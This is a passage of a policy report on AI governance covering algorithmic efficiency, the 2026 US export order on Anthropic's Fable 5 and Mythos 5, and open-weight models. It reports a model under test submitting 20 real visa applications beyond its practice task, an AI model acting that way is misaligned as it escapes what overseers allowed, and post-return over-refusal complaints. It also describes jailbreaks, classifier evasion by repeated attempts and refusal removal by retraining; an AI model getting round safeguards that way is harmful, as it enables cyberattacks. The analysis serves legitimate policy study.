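|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| 6 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 16 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 60 | 1.1 | 1.0 |

Hardware improvements make less difference than algorithmic improvements in every row. They have no effect on a legal threshold counted in FLOP, and a Chinese company that pays nearly five times the normal price for a rack of chips benefits little from falling prices elsewhere.

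### Why estimates of g run from 3 to 60

The figure of 3 comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which used more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. It found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. The 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months corresponds to a g between 1.8 and 5.3. The paper counted only pre-training, the first stage of training, so the figure of 3 leaves out gains from later stages and is probably too low for today's models.

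Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got 6. They put 179 models on one scale of capability by combining the results of 38 tests, and assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is how much a model gains from extra compute alone, and b is the quality of its algorithms and data. Estimating k requires models built to the same recipe with different amounts of compute. Only three such families had enough data, all versions of Meta's Llama. Their average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models, so g = e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6. Because k is in the exponent, a small change in k has a large effect on g. The Llama 2 models alone give a g of about 4, and the Llama 3.1 models give 20.

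The highest figures, 16 and 60, come from Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit with a team working on the technical side of AI governance. For each of a series of test scores, Scher identified the models that set a new low for the training compute used to reach it. He then fitted a line for each score to show how fast that minimum fell between 2023 and 2025. The median line gives 16, and an average weighted by his own judgement gives 60.

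The individual lines imply that the compute requirement falls by a factor of between two and almost 30,000 per year, mainly because each line is based on only a handful of models. For one score, the line begins with xAI's Grok 3. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with far less compute, and Scher acknowledges that algorithms did not improve that much in a week. When he removed Grok 3 and one large Llama model, the weighted average fell to 44 while the median stayed at 16, so the median is the safer of his two results. The rate also depends on the score chosen. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), the compute requirement halves every 7.7 months for 60% accuracy and in less than a month for 88%.

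Scher's estimate also differs because he was measuring how fast others catch up with an existing capability. This is easier than pushing the frontier forward because followers know that the goal is possible and can use distillation. The speed of catching up is what matters to a government that wants to keep an existing capability away from someone, so 3 is probably too optimistic for that purpose. But followers catch up more slowly if they cannot access the leader's methods. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that developers differ by up to a factor of 61 in the compute they need for the same capability, and suggests that some of the best techniques stay inside the companies that invent them.

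Some algorithmic improvements also save a lot of compute only in large training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared transformers with LSTMs at different sizes. According to Epoch AI's account of the results, a modern transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extrapolating to 10²³ FLOP, far beyond the experiments' maximum of 10¹⁸, gives a factor of more than 20,000. If the pattern is real, a developer confined to small runs gains much less from new algorithms than the averages suggest, and will wait longer than the table shows. That might change under a lasting limit. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) predicts that researchers who could not get more compute would look for methods suited to small runs, as university laboratories do now.

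Anson Ho, who led both of the earlier papers, now guesses that g is around 10, with an 80% chance that it lies between 2 and 50. He described this in Epoch AI's newsletter as a rough guess that could change from day to day. A hundredfold fall would take two years if g is 10. It would take 6.6 years if g is 2 and 1.2 years if g is 50.

### Who gains from efficiency

Better algorithms help the leaders as well as the followers. They lower costs, so more people can train a model of a given standard, and they let everyone train a better model with the compute they already have. Pilz and colleagues call these the access effect and the performance effect.

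Suppose g is 10, a leading company has 100 units of compute, and a small one has 1. After two years, the small company can train what the leader can train today, but the leader can then train a model that would take 10,000 units today. If both learn the new methods at the same time, the leader still reaches each new capability two years earlier. In practice, leaders also keep buying more chips. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute used for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year.

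So a limit on compute cannot deny anyone a fixed capability for good unless it keeps tightening. It can delay them, and the delay is longer if their own compute grows slowly. The Institute for Progress estimates that the United States has 16 times as much compute as China. If g is 3, a developer that far behind the leader would match the leader's present model in about 2.5 years without getting another chip. If its compute also grew fourfold a year, roughly the long-run trend for the largest training runs, it would take 13 months. Stopping a rival's compute from growing would therefore more than double the delay.

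Defenders can use such a delay to repair software, and Pilz and colleagues suggest that the leaders' better models could find the flaws. The researchers are less hopeful about biology, where even a much better model may not find a cure for a biological agent designed with a worse one. Leaders also lose their advantage when extra performance stops being useful. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so even the best-equipped laboratory has almost no advantage at that task.

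### Chips are still needed after training

A company needs chips to run a model after training it, and it needs more of them if it has many customers or wants the model to reason for longer before answering. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) cites research suggesting that using ten times as much compute per answer can improve a model as much as using three to ten times as much compute in training, until the gains level off. But if every answer takes 100 times the compute, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies of the model. A country short of chips could therefore have an excellent model and still get little work out of it.

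Ord expects this shift to make some forms of compute-based governance less effective, including data-centre monitoring, customer checks at cloud providers and export controls. Answering questions does not require all the chips to be in one place, so providers can spread the work over many smaller sites. He also thinks stolen and open-weight models would become less valuable to anyone who wants to use them widely, because the user would still have to pay for the computing needed to run them. Someone who needs only a few very good answers, for instance about a chemical weapon, would have more models to choose from.

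Whether Ord's point about export controls holds depends on whom the controls target. A terrorist who wants to ask an AI model a few questions can find enough chips anywhere. China could not get enough chips that way to run AI across its whole economy, because splitting the work among smaller sites does not reduce the total number of chips needed.

Limits on running models also weaken over time. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of achieving a given test score has fallen five- to tenfold a year, and that better algorithms alone cut it about threefold a year. Chips are also changing in ways that counting operations doesn't measure. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit calculations grew 2.6-fold.

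### Training across distant sites

If developers could easily train one model in many places, limits on the size of a single data centre would matter less. This is hard because chips normally share their results after every training step, and long-distance connections are too slow for that. Researchers get around this by letting each site train alone for hundreds of steps before the sites combine their results. Google DeepMind reduced communication 500-fold this way in 2023, in tests on small models. In late 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on machines on three continents. Training it took about 6 × 10²² FLOP by the usual rule of thumb, roughly a 350th of what GPT-4 took.

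These early results show that the method works, but not that anyone could train a frontier model with it in secret. A company can link its own large sites with fast private cables, and the new BIS rule already counts linked data centres as one. Someone hiding from a government would have to use small clusters and ordinary internet connections. In April 2026, MIRI published a study of whether such hidden training could undermine an international limit on AI development.

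### Why fixed FLOP thresholds age

The EU's AI Act applies extra duties to models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California's frontier AI law uses a threshold of 10²⁶, as did the 2023 US executive order, which President Trump has since revoked. Two trends are creating pressure to change these thresholds, one upward and one downward.

As algorithms improve, capable models fall below the threshold. A capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will take 10²⁵ in 2.1 years if g is 3, and in ten months if g is 16. Meanwhile, training runs keep growing, so the threshold covers more and more models that are no longer exceptional. GPT-4 was the first model above 10²⁵ FLOP, and Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took about 50 times that much. A regulator has to raise the threshold to exempt ordinary models, but lower it to cover efficient and dangerous ones.

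Training compute is also becoming a less reliable guide to which model is better. GPT-5 took less of it than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, because OpenAI put more effort into the later stages of training a smaller model. Yet Ho and colleagues give GPT-5 a higher capability score, 2.65 against 2.09. A training compute threshold set between the two would have covered only GPT-4.5, the weaker model. Extra reasoning when a model answers makes training compute an even worse guide. Ord gives the example of a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that performs like one trained with 10²⁷ because it uses 10,000 times as much compute to answer.

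Ord would still keep thresholds, since the most capable models will probably keep using a lot of training compute. He suggests adding a lower threshold for models that developers have trained to reason at length, or testing what models can do instead of relying on compute alone. The EU can already designate a model based on its capabilities, but he says California's law does not allow this.

Lowering the threshold every year will eventually stop working. *The Closing Window* warns that compute-based governance would probably become infeasible if one consumer graphics card were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. Training Grok 4 on a single H100 would take 28,000 years. Cutting that to one year would require the compute requirement to fall 28,000-fold, which would take 9.3 years if it fell 3-fold each year, 5.7 years if it fell 6-fold and 3.7 years if it fell 16-fold. Nobody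 knows whether algorithms can improve that much, and evidence that small training runs gain less from better algorithms suggests that it would take longer. Grok 4 is also only a stand-in for a catastrophically dangerous model, which might need far more compute.

### Are chips already finished as a control point?

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that smuggling and better algorithms have already undermined the idea that chips are a permanent chokepoint. It adds that the winner in AI may be whoever puts models to use fastest, which doesn't necessarily require the largest models or the best chips. It accepts that export controls limit Chinese companies' compute, but points out that DeepSeek still released a strong model at a much lower price than its American competitors charged.

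Chatham House is right that a limit on computing power is not permanent. On any of the published estimates, a developer with a hundredth of the compute needed to train today's best models will be able to train equally capable ones within a few years. DeepSeek is a good example of this access effect, in which more developers become able to train models of a given capability over time.

The evidence that chips have already lost their importance is much weaker. Compute still seems to matter most at the frontier. In the data behind *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, frontier training compute grew almost 5,000-fold, while algorithmic improvements shared across the industry added a factor of only 7.5. The other estimates of algorithmic progress are higher, so the exact split is doubtful. Inventing better algorithms also takes chips. A University of Chicago team, writing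 in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, found that the biggest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and test.

The argument about deployment arguably supports chip controls, because serving millions of users takes many chips even if each model is small. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has only about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre. China's chip shortage therefore limits how much AI it can run as well as what it can train.

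Controlling chips still lets governments influence who reaches new capabilities first and how widely a country can use them, but it is a poor way to stop people from eventually training a model as good as today's. Chatham House would add other controls, including compute thresholds, which also become less effective as training a model of a given capability takes less compute. It would also restrict who can use frontier models and what they can ask, and those restrictions do not depend on how much compute training takes.

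## Can a government decide who may use a model by regulating its developer?

A government can restrict who uses a frontier model because most developers keep the weights on their own servers and can cut off any customer. The US government first did this in June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using two new models. Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign nationals, and by the end of the day nobody had access to either model.

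### The Fable and Mythos order

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with different safeguards, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and refused many requests about cyber security. Mythos 5 refused fewer, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of organisations that would use it to defend computer systems. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model, and all but the most skilled human experts, at finding and exploiting software flaws.

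On 12 June, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model. This included foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available. National Law Review describes the order as the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

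Lutnick's letter contained no details of the danger. Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards, and used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Their report had reached the government. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports a further reason from a senior official, who claimed that Anthropic had not taken a request to fix the problem seriously enough. Another official said the company had claimed that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was unreachable at a wellness retreat. A source close to Anthropic denied that there was a retreat and said its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

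Anthropic objected that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. Many of the other models it tested found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same exploit code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a less capable Anthropic model, and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model. If those tests are right, the order could not have kept this ability from anyone. But Anthropic ran the tests itself and had the most to lose, and press reports described a more serious bypass. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, summarises those reports as saying that the jailbreak gave access to the model's unrestricted cyber abilities, such as finding previously unknown flaws.

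The order also stopped people who were using the models for cyber defence. More than 100 cyber security researchers objected to it publicly, according to Cyber Security News (2026). On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, but it returned first because the government could name the organisations that would use it. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, the day after Commerce lifted the controls on both models.

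By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that monitors conversations and blocks dangerous ones. It stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, and Fable 5 passes the blocked requests to an older model. Anthropic also promised to give the government early access to new models that materially advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, so that officials could test the models and their safeguards. It further promised to tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks, set aside substantial compute for government testing and research, and work towards a voluntary industry standard.

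Commerce cited some of these commitments as its reason for lifting the controls, according to Cyber Security News. They included an agreement to work with the government on how Anthropic releases future models. Officials thus gained a say in releases through a dispute over one jailbreak, although Congress had never given them that power.

### When is an answer an export?

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a confidential notice by which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) informs one company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Anthropic's customers could read the terms only because Bloomberg published the letter four days later.

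The letter covered people inside the United States through a rule on "deemed exports". If an Indian engineer in California reads controlled source code, the law can treat that as an export to India. The rule applies when a company "releases" technology or source code to a foreign national, so the legal question is whether answering a user's request releases the model.

*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, argues that such access is probably not an export. The user types a request and gets an answer, but never sees the weights, architecture or source code. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release if it does not reveal the technology. According to Mayer Brown, companies also still rely on three advisory opinions that BIS published between 2009 and 2014, which treated remote use of cloud software as not an export, provided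 that no technology or source code was transferred.

Commerce could reply that access to a model is equivalent to release because it makes distillation possible. The essay compares this to recovering the source code that programmers write from the object code that computers convert it into and run. Experts can sometimes do this, yet the deemed export rule excludes object code. Sharing object code has therefore not counted as releasing the underlying technology just because someone could recover it by a difficult and inefficient method.

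This is a good reading of the existing rules, but distillation may transfer more capability than the comparison suggests. The Institute for Progress thinks it helps Chinese developers make up about half of the lead that American compute should produce. If so, there is a case for Congress to regulate access, but not for Commerce to assume that Congress has already done so.

The legal grounds the letter cites also fit its restrictions poorly. One provision concerns military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia, but the letter applied to foreigners from every country and mentioned no military use. The other allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave officials some reason to worry about foreign intelligence services, but finds no precedent for a licence requirement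 that covers every foreign person worldwide.

A narrower order might have a better chance in court. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor whom the essay cites, suggests treating a model's individual answers as controlled technology if they contain information necessary to develop something that export law already restricts. An answer clearly reaches the user, so the government would not have to stretch the meaning of "release". But it would have to specify which answers it meant and which restricted items they helped to develop. Treasury sanctions are another option, since they already cover some cloud services, but Congress has barred the Treasury from using the relevant emergency powers to restrict "informational materials".

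Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, which left little for a court to halt. Any developer planning a release must now consider that the government might send another such letter.

### Voluntary review in the United States

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an order that appeared to rule out compulsory approval. Under Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), the government tests the cyber abilities of AI models against classified benchmarks, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which ones are "covered frontier models". A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and they jointly choose those partners. A draft from May allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry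 wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

The order adds that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or approval before release. This gives developers limited protection, because the order also leaves agencies' existing legal powers untouched, and Commerce claimed such a power under export law. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had worked with the US government on testing Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, but this cooperation did not protect it from the directive.

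On 26 June, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request and told officials who the partners were. It called this a short-term step and released the models more widely in July. Companies that sell to federal agencies may find such requests especially hard to refuse. TechTarget notes that nobody yet knows whether the review will be voluntary for them in practice.

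*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an article on the legal site Lawfare, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system, in which a company needs officials' consent before it can sell. No federal law requires this for AI models, but OpenAI delayed its general release at the government's request, and Anthropic had to satisfy officials to get its models back. An ordinary licensing law would at least specify what applicants must do. The administration had not published its framework by mid-October, so outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether developers could still share them with foreign governments.

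In public, the administration has preferred voluntary promises. On 29 September the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's official term for AI in general). According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), they agreed to monitor their models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, have an internal team check that the controls work, hire outside auditors and involve their boards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

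A few days later Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force, a group of federal officials with 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI. Soon afterward, Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had found a real government form online when its practice copy failed to load, and had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August. The force then told developers to disclose such incidents immediately (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). Its head, Jay Clayton, told an interviewer that Americans wanted the government to be "the cop on the beat" (MeriTalk, *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*).

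By mid-November the force was offering incentives instead. Bloomberg, citing an unnamed official, reported that the force had used a meeting to urge agencies to limit companies' legal liability for cyber incidents for 12 months, to encourage more of them to come forward. Officials at the meeting also discussed the pre-release tests under the June order, which remain voluntary. The Justice Department has issued guidance on how prosecutors should judge the compliance programmes of companies that build or use AI, but this concerns punishment after something has gone wrong.

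### Duties to report and powers to stop

Most AI laws that already apply to frontier developers require them to disclose information. Disclosure helps a government find out who has a dangerous capability, but does not let it keep the capability from anyone. A smaller group of laws and proposals would let an authority stop a model, and they differ in who decides and how much evidence they need.

| Law or proposal | Status in early December 2026 | What developers must do | What an authority can stop |
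|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Powers over general-purpose models apply since August 2026 | Test the most capable models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents | The European Commission can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled |
| California's SB 53 | In effect since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents | Nothing |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Publish safety plans, report incidents | Nothing |
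| Illinois' SB 315 | Audits start in 2028 | Have an independent auditor check compliance every year | Nothing |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in Congress | Report incidents, accept independent audits, keep assessing safety | The commerce secretary could suspend development, release or internal use |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Private draft | Test models, publish safety plans, accept outside reviews | A federal judge could halt a model at Commerce's request |
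| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bill in Congress | Get permission to develop and release advanced models | A new department could refuse permission or have a system disabled |

The three state laws give officials evidence and give the public some idea of what developers have promised. Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* notes that California's law applies to large developers and that Illinois will go further by requiring audits. An audit can establish whether a company follows its own safety plan, but a company with a weak plan can pass and still release a dangerous model. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, which is little for a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a single training run.

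The European Commission has much stronger powers under the EU's AI Act. It can demand documents, obtain access to a model and test it. If the evaluation raises a serious and well-founded concern about a large-scale risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk or take the model off the European market. A developer that disobeys faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Commission does not approve models before release, so it would usually act after people had started using them.

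The EU's powers also apply to American and Chinese developers that offer their models in Europe. This gives the Commission influence over companies it could never license in their home countries, but only to the extent that they value European customers. A model recalled in Europe could still run elsewhere.

Several proposals in Congress would let the government stop a model. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in June by Republican representative Jay Obernolte, would allow an emergency order if a model "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". The bill has 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Senators have separately discussed a duty of care, under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull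 Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the senators' draft would also let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws.

Anthropic's own draft bill would make it much harder for the government to block a model. The government could do so only if there was a foreseeable risk that the model would soon cause over $1 billion in damage, or kill or badly injure more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, and no other agency could suspend the model, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

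By Anthropic's account, Fable 5's jailbreak would have fallen far short of that standard because the flaws it exposed were minor and already known. Anthropic's bill would have prevented the June order, as one would expect of a bill written after it. The FRONTIER Act, which Anthropic did not write, would probably not have covered the jailbreak either, if Anthropic described the jailbreak correctly. Both proposals would replace the discretion Lutnick used with a test he would have had to meet.

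Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would pause work on advanced models until a new federal department was fully staffed and had written safety rules. After that, companies would need authorisation to develop or distribute such models. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the House version covers systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a threshold that GPT-4 passed in 2023 and that the department could adjust every year.

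None of these proposals is close to becoming law. Democrats take control of Congress in January, and some Republicans support stricter rules, but lawmakers have not agreed on the core ideas or on whether to override the states. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) also notes that Trump resists anything that might hinder the industry. For now, the US government can stop a model only by persuading its developer or by relying on a contested reading of export law.

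### Access tiers and jailbreaks

Developers had started giving different users different access before any government required it. In April 2026 Anthropic gave an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations through Project Glasswing. It wanted companies that maintain critical infrastructure to find and fix flaws in their software before attackers had an equally capable tool. When Fable 5 and Mythos 5 followed in June, the public got the same underlying model as these partners, but with stricter safeguards.

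OpenAI adopted a similar arrangement for GPT-6 Astra, which it began releasing in September. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers can use the model's full cyber abilities.

In both cases the developer limits a dangerous ability to vetted users and lets everyone else use the model for ordinary work. A government can influence this arrangement by helping to choose those users, as Executive Order 14409 provides. This approach is far more precise than the June letter, which shut out everyone, including Glasswing's defenders.

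Access tiers depend on safeguards that can separate dangerous requests from harmless ones, which often look alike. A programmer who asks a model to find flaws in code may own the code or may be planning to break into the company that owns it. Anthropic therefore sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. A wider margin stops more attackers but frustrates more customers. After Fable 5 returned, users complained that it refused basic biology questions and restricted their coding more than before, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, an online education company.

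The margin also makes some jailbreaks minor, meaning that the user gets an answer the classifier should have blocked but that was unlikely to do harm. Anthropic classes all the reported jailbreaks of Fable 5 as minor. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a wide range of them. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 by the end of June. But Anthropic expects that people will eventually find them for today's models, and thinks it is probably impossible to make any model completely resistant.

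Repeated attempts can defeat even a classifier that works 99% of the time. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic says that the few answers the technique in Amazon's report does get through are too vague to help an attacker. The failed attempts would also be on record, because Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to study jailbreaks, and it can close an attacker's account.

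Officials need a way to judge when a jailbreak is serious enough to justify cutting off access to a model. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score jailbreaks on how much they add to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack they help with, how much effort an attacker needs and how easily others can find the technique. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon finding would score low on the first measure, because weaker models could do the same work. A shared scale could have shortened the argument in June, but the companies drafting it would also be judged by it.

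A developer may also not know who is using its model. Many companies connect models to their own software, so an employee abroad may use Fable 5 through a sales tool without opening an account with Anthropic. National Law Review warned customers that their foreign staff might be using the models this way. A developer can vet a few hundred organisations and make them responsible for their employees, as it does with the restricted tiers, but checking every user of a public model would be far harder.

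### Foreign developers and the limits of an order

The June order showed how quickly a government can stop access to a model when one company holds the only copies. Officials sent one letter, and a model that Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people went offline the same day. Chip controls all work more slowly than that. Anthropic could also switch the models back on, because it still had the weights.

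The letter worked only on Anthropic, however. Washington can't expect Moonshot, which develops the Kimi models, to obey such a letter, and no developer can switch off weights that people have already downloaded. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* quotes Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, who argued that slowing development at home would not stop adversaries from advancing. He is right that a government can't keep these abilities from adversaries this way, but it can still gain time. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind in cyber abilities, as the UK AI Security Institute estimated, abilities similar to those of Mythos 5 would be free to download some time between October 2026 and January 2027. Keeping Mythos 5 restricted from June would have given defenders until then.

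Defenders benefit from that time only if they can use the model themselves. They could not during the first two weeks of the order, so the order delayed both repairs and possible attacks. Foreign defenders waited longer, because the exemption of 26 June led Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 only to American organisations. Anthropic was still negotiating access for its international partners when the controls ended.

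Cutting off foreign customers may also weaken this form of control in the long run. *Fable's Return and Fallout* argues that when countries see Washington restrict the best American models, they have a strong incentive to build their own or turn to less restrictive suppliers. If a French bank switches to a Chinese model, American officials can no longer cut it off, and American companies can no longer monitor its use of AI. It is unclear how many foreign customers left after June, and few countries can afford to build a frontier model. But foreign customers now know they can lose access overnight for reasons that have nothing to do with them.

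### Who would hold the power?

Giving officials control over releases concentrates power, and Anthropic's history with the government shows why people worry about that. In February 2026 the Pentagon labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" after Anthropic refused to supply a model without safeguards against use in mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. The label stopped the Defense Department and its partners from using Anthropic's products. Four months later, another department effectively took the company's best models off the market with a letter that did not explain why. The two decisions may be unrelated. But when officials can act in secret and without stating their evidence, a company cannot tell a security measure from retaliation, and it has good reason to give them what they want.

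Review can also favour large companies over small ones. Anthropic offered the government dedicated staff and a significant share of its compute. If officials come to expect such offers, a start-up may struggle to match them. Companies selected as trusted partners also get a head start, because they can use the best models while their competitors wait. DeepLearning.AI fears that a captured regulator would let only a few models through.

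The rules could exempt small companies, but the exemption might also cover a dangerous one. Anthropic's proposed framework covers a developer of very large models only if its yearly revenue from AI exceeds $500 million or its yearly spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion. Those limits would exempt most start-ups. But Grok 4 cost about $490 million to train, so a company could in principle pay for one such run and stay below both limits.

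The June order suggests that officials will use whatever power they can find, whether or not Congress passes a law, so the practical choice may be between a secret letter and a public procedure. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and another vice chair of the task force, is more wary of Congress. He warned in November that "535 legislators" might write a regulation that could kill the industry, according to Reuters' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*.

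A statute with published criteria and review by a judge would address much of the worry about officials acting arbitrarily, but would make the power harder to use. Some of the best evidence about a model's cyber abilities comes from classified benchmarks, which a company cannot easily challenge in open court. Under a standard as high as Anthropic's, Commerce would also have to show that a model was likely to cause a disaster before anyone had used it for an attack. It would often lack that proof in the first days after a release, when cutting off access would do the most good.

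## What happens once a model's weights are published, copied or stolen?

An order like the one that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline works only while nobody but the developer has a copy of the weights. Once someone else has a copy, the developer can't see or refuse that person's requests, or end their access by closing an account.

Copying a model's weights costs almost nothing. GLM-5.4, which the Chinese company Zhipu (Z.ai) released in November 2026, builds on a model with 750 billion weights, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). At one byte per weight, a model of that size takes up 750 gigabytes. It would fit on an external hard drive, and a one-gigabit-per-second connection could send it in under two hours.

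In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of LLaMA, a language model, only to researchers it had approved. Within about a week somebody had posted them on an internet forum. Meta could ask websites to take the file down, but it couldn't delete the copies people had already downloaded.

Whoever holds the weights can also change them. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but a little more training can often undo this. Other safeguards, such as classifiers and account checks, run on the developer's servers and don't come with the file. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) therefore considers the risk of misuse irreversible once a model with dangerous abilities is released (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). When AISI tested DeepSeek's open-weight V4-Pro, the model occasionally refused a cyber task, and the testers got past this by asking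 again a few times.

### How far open-weight models trail

How much a release matters depends on how close the model is to the frontier. Epoch AI used its Capabilities Index to measure how far open-weight models lagged behind the leading model on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. It took the best open-weight model available that day and counted the time since the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better than that model. The lag averaged four months, or 8 points on the index (90% confidence interval 7 to 11), which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

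The result depends on what counts as catching up, because the scores are uncertain. Epoch AI recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the test results. It used a generous standard, counting an open model as having caught up with an older one if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. If the open model's score has to be higher outright, the average lag is six months. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, which came out in April 2026, scored 151.6. That was above GPT-5's 150 but below the 153.5 of Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had released five months earlier.

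The true lag may be even longer. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune the models more closely to public tests. Closed developers also don't release some of their best models. An earlier Epoch AI study found that the lag averaged three months from January 2023 to October 2025, so open models do not seem to be catching up with the frontier in general ability.

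AISI's estimate of the lag in cyber abilities is four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On simulated attacks against whole networks, it only matched Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. One of these simulations has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The networks had no active defenders, so a high score does not mean a model could break into a well-protected company.

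Other tests put the lag at the upper end of AISI's range. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported in October that the best open model, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind in cyber abilities. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

### What the delay is worth to defenders

Defenders can repair software during the lag before open models catch up, but the lag may not stay the same length. AISI warns that its measurements don't predict when open models will match the large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. Kimi K3 had not matched them by July. The joint British and American evaluation, which tested Kimi K3 on flaws in Chrome, put it ahead of GLM-5.2, according to The Decoder. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

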